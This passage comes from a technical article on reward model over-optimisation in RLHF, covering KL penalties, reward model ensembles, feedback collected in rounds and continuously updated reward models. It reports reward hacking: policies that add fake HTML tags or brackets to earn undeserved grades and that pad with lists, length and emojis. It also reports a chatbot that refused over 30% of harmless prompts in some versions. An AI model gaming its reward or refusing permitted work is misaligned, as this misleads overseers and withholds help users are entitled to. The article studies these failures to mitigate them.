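where σ is the standard deviation of true values, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A policy that stays too close to the reference policy wastes data, and one that moves much further than log(pM) has run out of information about which answers are good. Doubling the comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra movement.

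Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule shows how a KL budget should grow but not where it should start. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers to approximate the ideal policy under a KL penalty. PPO gains less reward at the same KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence for a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. The different curves that Gao and colleagues found may therefore be due in large part to how the algorithms work, as well as to the reward models.

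Replacing the scoring network with a language model does not remove the problem. In an experiment from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model graded answers to school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 5. Its prompt included the correct answer, so it only had to check whether each answer matched. Without any constraint on the policy, the grades rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had learned to get undeserved high grades by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

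### The KL penalty and early stopping

Developers can limit the damage without new feedback by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, where the reward model is more reliable. In the mathematics experiment, a KL penalty prevented the worst exploitation. The paper's own method, which penalises steep gradients during training, also prevented it and led to better final performance. The method is based on the finding that gradients grew larger when the exploitation began. However, for some proxy rewards, the method could itself cause reward hacking, according to the paper.

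The weaker the KL penalty, the more the optimal policy magnifies errors in the reward model's scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between training on the proxy and training on the gold reward grows exponentially with the size of these errors and with 1/β, where β is the penalty's coefficient.

A strong penalty also blocks real improvements. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the simulation with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. With a single reward model, they had to raise the penalty coefficient to 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it discourages new kinds of answers whether or not they are useful.

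Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping, or ending the run before the gold reward starts to fall. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and those with stronger penalties settled at an earlier point on it. Lambert, by contrast, says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their result might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, neither remedy can achieve a higher gold reward than the peak of the curve.

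Developers who want to stop at the peak can't locate it from the proxy reward alone. One approach is to split the comparisons in half, train a reward model on each half, and use one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Lambert shows an example from Anthropic's 2022 work in which the two models' scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, then diverged.

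A second reward model can only detect errors that it does not share. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, a larger reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons detected less over-optimisation than PaLM 2, a language model that had never seen those data. A developer who relied on the larger reward model alone would have stopped training the policy too late. Asking people to compare a few saved checkpoints would avoid this problem, but those comparisons are new feedback, even if the reward model never trains on them.

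*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training a policy more conservatively on stored data, which keeps it closer to the reference policy, can amplify reward hacking when the policy later trains online. The policy can still move far from the reference policy during online training, and the failure arises when it reaches answers outside the reward models' training distribution.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

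Another approach, unlike the remedies so far, changes the scores themselves, lowering them for answers about which the reward model is uncertain. Developers can train several reward models (an ensemble) on the same comparisons with different random seeds and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the ensemble's scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

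Suppose five reward models score one answer at 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and all five score another at 0.8. Averaging favours the first answer, with a mean of 1.0, although only one model rates it highly. Two pessimistic rules favour the second answer, which scores 0.8 under both. Taking the lowest score gives the first answer 0.4, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it 0.5.

In the simulation, combining five small reward models with either pessimistic rule prevented over-optimisation under best-of-n, even when choosing among 12,500 answers. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging the models' scores also prevented over-optimisation, except when the labels included these errors. Under PPO, pessimism reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty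 with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large.

McKinney and colleagues saw a similar benefit from averaging five reward models in a two-room grid that rewarded staying in the inner room. The first policy rarely visited the outer room, so single reward models sometimes gave places there high scores by accident, and some new policies went to those places. With the averaged reward, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

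Ensembles work to the extent that their members make different errors. In the first worked example, averaging five reward models with independent errors would cut the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raise the true gain of the best of 100 answers from 1.8 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for a perfect reward model. If half of each model's error variance came from an error they all shared, five models would give a gain of 2.0, and no number of models would raise it above 2.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove in general that an ensemble with unbiased errors approaches the gold reward as it grows, and that shared errors remain at any size.

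Real reward models share many of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of simulated ones and found smaller benefits from ensembles than Coste and colleagues had. With their largest trained reward models on the summarisation task, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared a pretraining run and 90% with five from separate pretraining runs. Separate pretraining gives more varied errors, but it takes far more compute than training several reward models from one pretrained network.

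Even these ensembles of reward models rewarded some of the same faults. On a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. On the summarisation task, raters had slightly preferred longer summaries, and the trained policy's summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy instead made the policy write shorter summaries and leave out numbers, which reduced the number of claims that could be wrong.

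In each case the ensemble's members agreed, so pessimism, which relies on disagreement, could not help. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but underestimate it far from those data, where all the networks may extrapolate in the same way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews work from 2022 that had already found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error. The 2022 researchers attributed this partly to the members' shared pretrained network.

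More recent proposals measure uncertainty in other ways. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a single reward model for best-of-n selection and subtracts a separate estimate of how unfamiliar each answer is from that answer's score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for reward models that output a distribution of scores, from which developers can derive the right amount of pessimism mathematically instead of choosing a rule by hand. Such methods can make a policy avoid answers that the reward model cannot score reliably, but developers still need human judgments to find out whether any of those answers are good.

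## How does collecting feedback in rounds work, and how much does it help?

KL penalties and pessimistic scores keep a policy away from answers that its reward model scores unreliably. Developers can instead ask people to judge those answers. They train the policy for a while, have raters compare its new answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and train the policy again. Each cycle is a round, and the reward model stays fixed only while the policy trains.

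### The steps of a round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the procedure as an algorithm. In each round, developers:

1. sample two answers to each of a set of prompts from the previous round's policy (in the first round, from the initial policy);
2. have raters choose the better answer in each pair;
3. combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds;
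4. train a new reward model on the combined data, starting from the same pretrained network every time;
5. decide whether to score answers with the new reward model alone or together with older ones;
6. choose a starting point for the policy and train it on the scores.

Developers have a choice to make in each of steps 3, 5 and 6. In step 3, they can keep every comparison, keep only the newest batch, or sample from each batch so that the total stays the same size. Keeping everything gives the reward model the most data to learn from, but training it takes more compute with every round.

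The choice of data can also change which answer the reward model scores highest. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the first reward model scored B above A, but one fitted only to comparisons of the next policy's answers scores A about 0.19 above B. If developers keep equal numbers of comparisons from both rounds, A and B score the same, because the pooled data still include B's easy wins over C, which the policy now seldom gives.

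In step 5, developers who want to use older reward models can average all the models' scores or take the lowest. They can also average the models' parameters into a single model, which takes less compute because only one model has to score each answer.

In step 6, the policy can restart from the initial policy, continue from the previous round's policy, or start from a blend of parameters:

new start = (1 − η) · previous start + η · previous policy

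Each round, the policy continues from where it stopped if η is 1 and restarts from the initial policy if η is 0. Restarting discards the previous round's policy training, including any faults the policy picked up, so only the comparisons and the reward models carry over the results of earlier rounds.

### Why raters should judge the current policy

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the answers a policy learns to give. Suppose it scores every answer correctly except one, which it overrates by 5 points and which makes up 1 in 10,000 answers in the data. The average squared error on the data is 25/10,000, or 0.0025. If the policy learns to give that answer half the time, the average squared error on its answers is 12.5, which is 5,000 times as large.

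The factor of 5,000 is the ratio between how often the policy gives the answer (0.5) and how often the answer appears in the data (0.0001). Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, build their analysis on the largest such ratio. If μ is the distribution of answers that raters compared, μ covers a policy π with constant C when

π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and answer y

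According to one theorem, a policy trained on a learned reward model falls short of the best achievable value of gold reward minus the KL penalty by at most an amount proportional to C · √ε. Here ε is the reward model's average squared error on answers like those in the data, and C is a constant that must hold for every policy within the KL divergence that training could reach. The theorem also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded.

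The proof bounds the error on the policy's answers using the error on the data. Training depends on the gap between two answers' scores, and each answer can be up to C times as common under the policy as in the data. The average squared error of the gap can therefore grow by a factor of up to C², and its square root by up to C.

A KL penalty does not necessarily keep C small. It limits the average logarithm of the ratio, but C depends on the largest ratio, and Song and colleagues point out that this can still be exponentially large. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an Anthropic run from 2022 in which the average ratio passed e²⁵, or about 72 billion. No dataset of practical size sampled from the starting policy would contain many answers with ratios that large.

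Song and colleagues analyse one fixed dataset and leave newly labelled answers to future work, but the same ratio can be used to measure what a round achieves. Suppose half the answers in the data come from an old policy and half from the current one. Any answer that the current policy gives with probability p then has probability at least p/2 in the data, so the ratio for the current policy is at most 2. With equal batches from k policies, it is at most k for each of them. In the example, the overrated answer would make up about a quarter of the pooled answers, and a reward model that overrated it by 5 points would no longer fit the data.

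This limit applies only to the policies that supplied the answers. The next policy will shift again, and how well the data cover it depends on how far it shifts before raters see its answers. Keeping only the newest comparisons is also risky if the policy restarts from the beginning, because its first answers will resemble the oldest batch, which the new reward model was not trained on. McKinney and colleagues' robots may have failed for a similar reason, since reward models trained mostly on good running were poor at training a new policy from scratch.

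Reweighting old comparisons can provide some of the benefit without new labels. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an old comparison more weight when the current policy would be more likely to produce its answers, and retrains the reward model after every few policy updates. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. An ordinary reward model evidently uses some of its capacity on answers the current policy is unlikely to produce. But reweighting cannot help with an answer that is missing from the data, and a dataset of 1,000 pairs would have only an 18% chance of containing the one-in-10,000 answer.

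### Early practice with human raters

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, each time starting from the pretrained network and using all the labels collected so far, while the policy carried on training. They compared this with collecting the same number of labels before training began. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its detailed results. For summaries of news articles, the figure was 65%. Continuing feedback brought no clear gain on the two style tasks, with win rates of 50% and 52%.

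Each of these figures comes from 1,024 texts, with three raters voting on each, so chance in the choice of texts cannot explain a 64% win rate, but differences between training runs might. On the Reddit task, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time. If doubling the labels can appear to do that much harm, a lead of 28 or 30 points from single runs is modest evidence, though the agreement in direction between the two summarisation datasets strengthens it.

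Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks gained nothing because they needed so little data. Coverage may be another reason. The team held the style policies to a KL divergence of 6 or 10 nats, so the policies' answers may have stayed close enough to the original data for the first reward model to keep working.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large project to collect feedback in rounds for a general chatbot. The team, at Anthropic, had found that its reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between good answers. About once a week, it had crowdworkers compare answers from its best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and then new policies. Since reinforcement learning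 makes a policy's answers less varied, the team deployed several snapshots at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to one trained on a fixed dataset. But the newer models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison of two 52-billion-parameter policies. One was trained with a reward model built from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other's reward model used the same number of comparisons, split evenly between early models, best-of-n selection and policies trained in rounds. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

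This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. It does not isolate the effect of rounds, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n selection. The experiment also tested only helpfulness, with one run per condition.

The final reward model picked the preferred answer in 74% of held-out pairs from the early models, 70% of those from best-of-n selection and 67% of those from the later policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to good answers being harder to tell apart. Accuracy on the newest batch can therefore fall from round to round even when the reward model is improving. The reward model's scores also predicted gains that did not match those that crowdworkers reported.

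Meta followed the same pattern for Llama 2, a family of language models it released in 2023. Raters supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Meta trained five successive chat versions and collected new comparisons on the latest one before each update. It trained one version only on answers from the immediately preceding version, and the new version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. Developers therefore have to choose which past data to keep for training the policy as well as the reward model.

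Most open-source projects cannot afford human raters in every round. Dong and colleagues instead trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to label the answers from each new policy. The policy then learns from comparisons of its current answers, but the preference model stays fixed and no new human preference data is collected. Researchers also call this "online" or "iterative" training, so gains reported under those names do not always come from new human feedback.

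### Four rounds in simulation

Wolf and colleagues tested the three choices using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated rater. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models that trained it had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds for each combination of choices, with eight random seeds for all but one combination, which had four. Throughout training, they measured the gold reward on 2,000 prompts that neither network had trained on.

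After a single round, the gold reward collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the initial policy. After four rounds with restarts from the initial policy, it stayed positive at that distance, whichever comparisons the researchers had kept. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three.

Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from every batch did slightly better than using only the newest batch, and allowing the sample to repeat prompts made little difference.

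Pooling also quadruples the data by the fourth round, which may explain much of its advantage. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and the first round here supplied only 1,000. The runs that used only the newest batch kept the amount of data fixed, always training the reward model on comparisons for 1,000 prompts. These runs also improved greatly over the first round, so judging a later policy's answers must help even without more data.

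When the reward models were small, averaging all their scores or parameters gave about the same result as using the newest model alone. With larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score helped much more, and by the fourth round the results were close to those from pooling the data.

The starting point of the policy had a larger effect. Restarting each round from the initial policy was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward models were training on new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Once a policy has nearly stopped giving certain answers, a better reward model has few chances to reward them.

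Blending parameters worked better than continuing, and the average improved with every round. But blending still performed worse than restarting and could not recover the seeds that had over-optimised most. A developer who wants to keep a policy between rounds therefore has a strong reason to stop each round early. However, restarting limits how far the policy can improve, because it has to relearn everything within a single round.

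Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every combination of choices. Average scores did not show all of it, so the researchers also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions matched best when the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data, and diverged again as the policy moved further away. They diverged fastest in the first round. This is expected from the coverage argument, because each new reward model eventually has to score answers that its own data do not cover.

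Further rounds may not remove the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues take the idea of a *performatively stable* model from research on predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is stable in this sense if training a policy on it, then refitting it to comparisons of that policy's answers, produces the same reward model. The example with answers A, B and C reaches such a point. If developers use only the newest comparisons and restart the policy each time, A's lead over B settles at about 0.16. A theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO can turn a small change in scores into a large change in the policy, so the guarantee does not apply to RLHF.

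An unwanted pattern can also persist through several rounds before it weakens. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes an experiment on a bias that RLHF amplified. In each new round, the researchers used the best policy so far to sample four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They pooled all the data and restarted from the initial policy, as Wolf and colleagues recommend. The bias grew as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, grew more slowly in the fourth, and was much weaker only in the fifth. By then the policy's win rate was also improving less.

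### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the longest published record of working in rounds with real users. It describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta began testing the first seven, mainly in-house, in January 2024 and released the other eight to the public between August 2024 and April 2025.

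The stated goal was engagement, so annotators ranked alternative answers by how engaging they were, and Meta trained 70-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward models on the rankings. Meta's choices resembled the best combination in the simulation. It trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and started policy training from Llama 3.1, a general language model, although it also trained the policy on answers selected from the policy's recent versions.

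Before launch, people compared the chatbot with GPT-4o as a fixed baseline. The chatbot's win rate rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Against its immediate predecessor, each version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of human judgements, while the reward model's estimates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. The reward model's estimates correctly showed improvement but overstated its size.

The following table gives the accuracy of four reward models from late 2024 on four batches of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The first figure in each cell is for finished conversations that annotators read, and the second is for live conversations that they held with the chatbot.

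| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

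By October, the September reward model was no better than chance on live conversations. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points and hardly changed accuracy on older batches. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to consistent annotator instructions, which kept old and new labels from conflicting.

It is less clear that changes in the policy caused the drop. Accuracy on finished conversations dropped at once to about 57% and stayed there, but it should have kept falling if the policy's answers had drifted steadily away from the September data. The batches may also have differed in their prompts, annotators or mix of tasks.

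Label noise also makes these figures hard to interpret, because it can hide most of a reward model's improvement. In a separate test, three annotators judged each pair. Training a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair raised its accuracy on labels chosen the same way only from 59.0% to 60.2%, but raised its accuracy on pairs where all three agreed from 66.8% to 71.0%.

### Tests on live users

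Meta tested each release by giving the new version to one randomly chosen group of users and the current version to another for seven days. It measured engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days, or other intervals in the period, on which users engaged. Depth is the amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight public releases raised both, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

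Meta changed more than the feedback between versions. Version 9 added pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only chatbot. Version 10 let the chatbot send pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for a further 2.1% rise. In another test, replacing an online form of DPO with GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%. The seven successes are therefore evidence for Meta's whole development process, which included updating the reward model.

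One live test isolated the effect of recent data more closely. Meta trained two policies from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and the other on conversations with earlier versions. Training on recent conversations raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% compared with training on older ones. The test varied the prompts but not the comparisons used to train the reward model. However, the prompts included the chatbot's own earlier replies, so the older prompts also reflected how past policies had behaved.

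A rise in engagement does not show that people liked the answers more or benefited from them, since people can spend longer with a product that serves them worse. Meta found a related problem when it considered training directly on users' reactions. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up would reward both. The team decided not to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning and used them only to help select examples for supervised training.

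### The release that failed

Version 12 did worst in the live tests. It raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, although the reward model had scored its answers above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts. Successful versions usually won on 50% to 65% of them. On prompts from internal testing, version 12 won 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into producing answers that the reward model could not score reliably.

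The policy over-optimised within a single round, despite experience from 11 earlier versions and a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Collecting feedback in rounds did not prevent the failure, but it limited it to one release because the live test exposed the problem before the next version.

Meta then limited how far each round could go. It now aims for a reward model win rate of about 60% over the previous version, treats anything above 65% as a warning, and checks whether the results on user and internal prompts diverge. These checks work like early stopping, with the previous version as the reference point. Engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15, which stayed within the limits. That is encouraging, but the threshold is based on one clear failure, and Meta also revised its annotators' instructions and data mixture at the same time because version 12 had overused emojis.

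A new reward model cannot correct every fault of this kind. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the policy could gain nothing by using them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team also had to clean the prompts.

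Several other faults appeared and then receded over a few versions. For example, refusals of harmless requests exceeded 30% on internal prompts in versions 5 and 6, then fell to about 20% by version 15. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, but say it depends on thorough monitoring. The team tracked refusals, emojis and a preachy tone, and could aim new annotation at them.

### Simulated and human evidence

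Simulations are a better guide than human studies to the choices within a round. Wolf and colleagues could run most combinations eight times because they needed no human raters, whereas studies with human raters usually compare single runs. Their ranking of the choices may not hold for larger models, however. The policies were tiny by current standards, and a KL coefficient of 0.0001 let them move hundreds of nats from the reference policy. Up to about 50 nats, the different ways of combining reward models gave similar results. People might also change their standards between batches, which a simulated rater never does, and this could make old human comparisons less useful to keep.

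Human studies are needed to show that rounds help with real raters, and the equal-sized comparison by Bai and colleagues is the strongest evidence that they do. But in both that comparison and the simulation, the final judge was either the source of the training labels or drawn from the same pool, so a policy could have gained by exploiting that judge's quirks. Meta's live tests are less exposed to this problem because annotators supplied the labels but users' behaviour decided the result. However, *CharacterFlywheel* reports no live test of two otherwise identical policies trained on an old and a new reward model, so we don't know how much of the gains came from updating the reward model.

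## Can the reward model be updated continuously during training?

When developers update the reward model in rounds, it falls behind the policy during each round and catches up only at the next. They can instead update it continuously, in small steps while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017 with video clips that raters could judge in seconds. Each update needs information about the answers the policy now gives, which can come from new comparisons, example answers, programs that check results or, in some methods, only the reward model's own scores. How well continuous updating works depends heavily on which source is used.

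### New comparisons

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* tests four ways of using the same number of comparisons. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model on up to 200,000 prompts. The policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and a simulated rater chose one. The rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. It chose randomly, using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model, so the better answer sometimes lost. Choices arrived in batches of 64.

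1. In offline training, the starting policy writes all the answers. The team trains one reward model on the choices, freezes it and trains the policy.
2. In periodic training, the team collects 400 batches (25,600 choices) on the latest policy's answers. It then trains a new reward model on all the choices so far and a new policy from the original starting point, and repeats the cycle.
3. In online training, the reward model and the policy both change slightly after every batch.
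4. Information-directed exploration is online training in which the system also selects which two answers the rater compares.

Periodic training proceeds in rounds. Shorter rounds reportedly give better results but require more retraining from scratch, which online training avoids.

In the online scheme, the reward model first takes a training step on the 64 new choices. The policy then generates 16 answers to each of the 64 prompts behind those choices and to each of 64 other prompts, and the reward model scores all 2,048 answers. The policy trains on two pairs per prompt, mostly pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, so 64 choices lead to updates on 256 pairs. Updating the policy directly from the choices worked better than offline training but much less well than online training with a reward model. Even when feedback arrives continuously, a reward model is useful because it applies each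 judgement to answers that nobody compared.

### Preventing collapse

Earlier online methods tended to collapse: after some number of batches, the policy's performance dropped sharply. Developers can return to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lower the learning rate to delay it. In the team's tests, both remedies gave a worse policy than a small change to the training signal. When answer A is paired with answer B, the update to A has strength

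p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would choose A, and ε is a small positive constant that the team calls an affirmative nudge. Suppose p is 0.7. Without the constant, A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2. With ε at 0.05 (an invented value), A gets +0.25 and B gets −0.15, so training encourages the better answer more strongly than it discourages the worse one.

The evidence for the nudge is experimental, but there is a plausible explanation. Making B less likely moves probability to other answers, including strange ones that the policy has never produced and the reward model has never scored. A constant added to every reward would normally cancel out on average, but here it does not, because the policy writes its candidate answers using only the five most likely tokens at each step. On average, the nudge raises the combined probability of those five tokens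 and lowers that of all the others, which works against the drift towards strange text.

The team also replaced the usual fixed reference policy with a running average of the policy's parameters. The KL penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go. This is less risky when new preference choices keep covering the policy's latest answers. The offline scheme used the same moving reference with a frozen reward model, which may have put it at a disadvantage, although the team did select the best saved checkpoint for that scheme.

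### Choosing what to ask

Sixteen answers to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, and many of them would do little to improve the reward model. To find the useful ones, the team attached 100 small networks to the reward model. Each produces its own score from the same internal representation of the answer, and together they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. For every pair, the system calculates each network's probability that the first answer wins, then sends the rater the pair for which these probabilities have the highest variance.

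This rule distinguishes a near tie from a lack of knowledge. If all 100 networks put the probability at 50%, the variance is zero because they all rate the answers about equally good. If half put it at 20% and half at 80%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.09, and the rater's choice will support one half's prediction over the other's. For a prompt in the paper about whether a remark on water in food is positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

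This system uses disagreement among its networks to find out whether uncertain answers are good, whereas the pessimistic ensembles described earlier use it to steer the policy away from them. Neither can detect errors that all its networks share, and such errors are likely in this system because its 100 networks rely on one underlying network.

### How large is the gain?

With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same win rate over the starting policy as offline training with 200,000. The team reports that updating online and selecting pairs each contributed large gains.

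The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)⁻ᵇ

to each scheme, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. On the extended curves, 1 million choices with exploration match 1 billion offline. The largest offline run used 200,000 choices, so this comparison extends its curve to 5,000 times as much data. It also assumes that both win rates would keep approaching 100% in the same way as before.

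The tenfold gain was measured in a simulation. The simulated rater that supplied the choices also judged the final answers, so a policy could score higher by learning that rater's quirks. The simulated rater also responded instantly. With human raters, collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 would mean either waiting for feedback about 310 times or training on slightly outdated feedback.

### Demonstrations

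A demonstration, which is an example of a good answer, can be compared with any new answer the policy writes, unlike a preference label that covers only two old answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a classifier as the reward model. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration rather than the policy's own. During training, the method refits the classifier to the policy's recent answers, giving half the total weight to the initial data. This is called adversarial training because the policy learns to produce answers that the classifier misclassifies as demonstrations, while the classifier learns to distinguish the policy's answers from demonstrations.

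The classifier was simple enough to inspect, with eight features of each answer as its inputs, including length, mix of topics, and another language model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, had already trained to imitate these demonstrations.

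In one experiment, the researchers fitted the classifier once and froze it. Its weights rewarded longer answers. During training, the policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Ignoring interactions with other features, that growth would multiply by about ten the odds that the classifier labeled an answer as an adult demonstration. Eventually the classifier scored a policy answer above a demonstration about 92% of the time.

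When the researchers refitted the classifier during training, answers stayed near 648 tokens. Long answers had become typical of the policy, so they no longer looked like demonstrations, and the reward for length disappeared.

The following table gives win rates against the original Qwen model, excluding ties, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Imitation alone had reached 79.0%.

| Starting policy and features | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
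|---|---|---|
| After imitation, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| After imitation, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Training on the frozen classifier undid most of the benefit of imitation. But once the researchers removed length from the features, refitting made little difference, and the remaining gaps are within the margin of error. Nearly all of refitting's advantage came from closing the length shortcut, which a developer who knew about it could have closed by hand. Refitting is more valuable for shortcuts nobody anticipated. It is still only a partial fix, since removing length helped the policy that started from the original model much more than refitting did.

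Refitting also helps only with what the classifier's eight features measure. If none of them reflects whether an answer invents facts, the classifier cannot learn to penalise invention, however often the researchers refit it. The reward also measures resemblance to the demonstrations rather than quality. Wiliński and colleagues point out that the signal weakens as the policy's answers approach the demonstrations. An answer better than any demonstration might score lower because it is different.

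### Checkable outcomes

In mathematics, a program can mark each new final answer right or wrong with very little compute. A reward model can still help, because a single mark on a long solution does not show which steps were good. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score, at each point in a solution, how likely the text so far is to lead to a correct final answer. Steps that raise the score earn credit. The training labels come from the program's marks, with every partial solution on the way to a correct answer counted as a success.

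A reward model that estimates how often the policy will complete a partial solution correctly goes out of date as the policy changes, even if its estimates were perfect at the start. Suppose the early policy completes a half-finished solution correctly 20% of the time, and the improved policy does so 60% of the time. The correct estimate for the same text has risen from 0.2 to 0.6.

Simply training the reward model on each new batch failed in an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward model's accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. The labels were accurate and plentiful but unbalanced. On easy problems almost all of the policy's answers are correct, so a reward model can lower its loss by recognising easy problems, without learning to tell a good solution from a bad one.

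Gao, Chen and colleagues made two corrections. The first gives each correct answer a weight of 1 − μ and each incorrect answer a weight of μ, where μ is the share of the policy's answers to the problem that are correct. If seven of eight answers are correct, each of the seven has a weight of 1/8 and the incorrect one has a weight of 7/8, so the two groups have equal total weight. If all eight are correct, the problem has no effect on the update.

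The second correction adds log(μ/(1 − μ)) to the reward model's score when calculating the loss. In the example this is log 7, or about 1.9. Ignoring the method's safety margin, a score of zero then corresponds to a predicted success rate of seven in eight. The reward model no longer has to learn how hard the problem is, only what separates better attempts from worse ones. Either correction alone prevented the collapse, and using both worked best.

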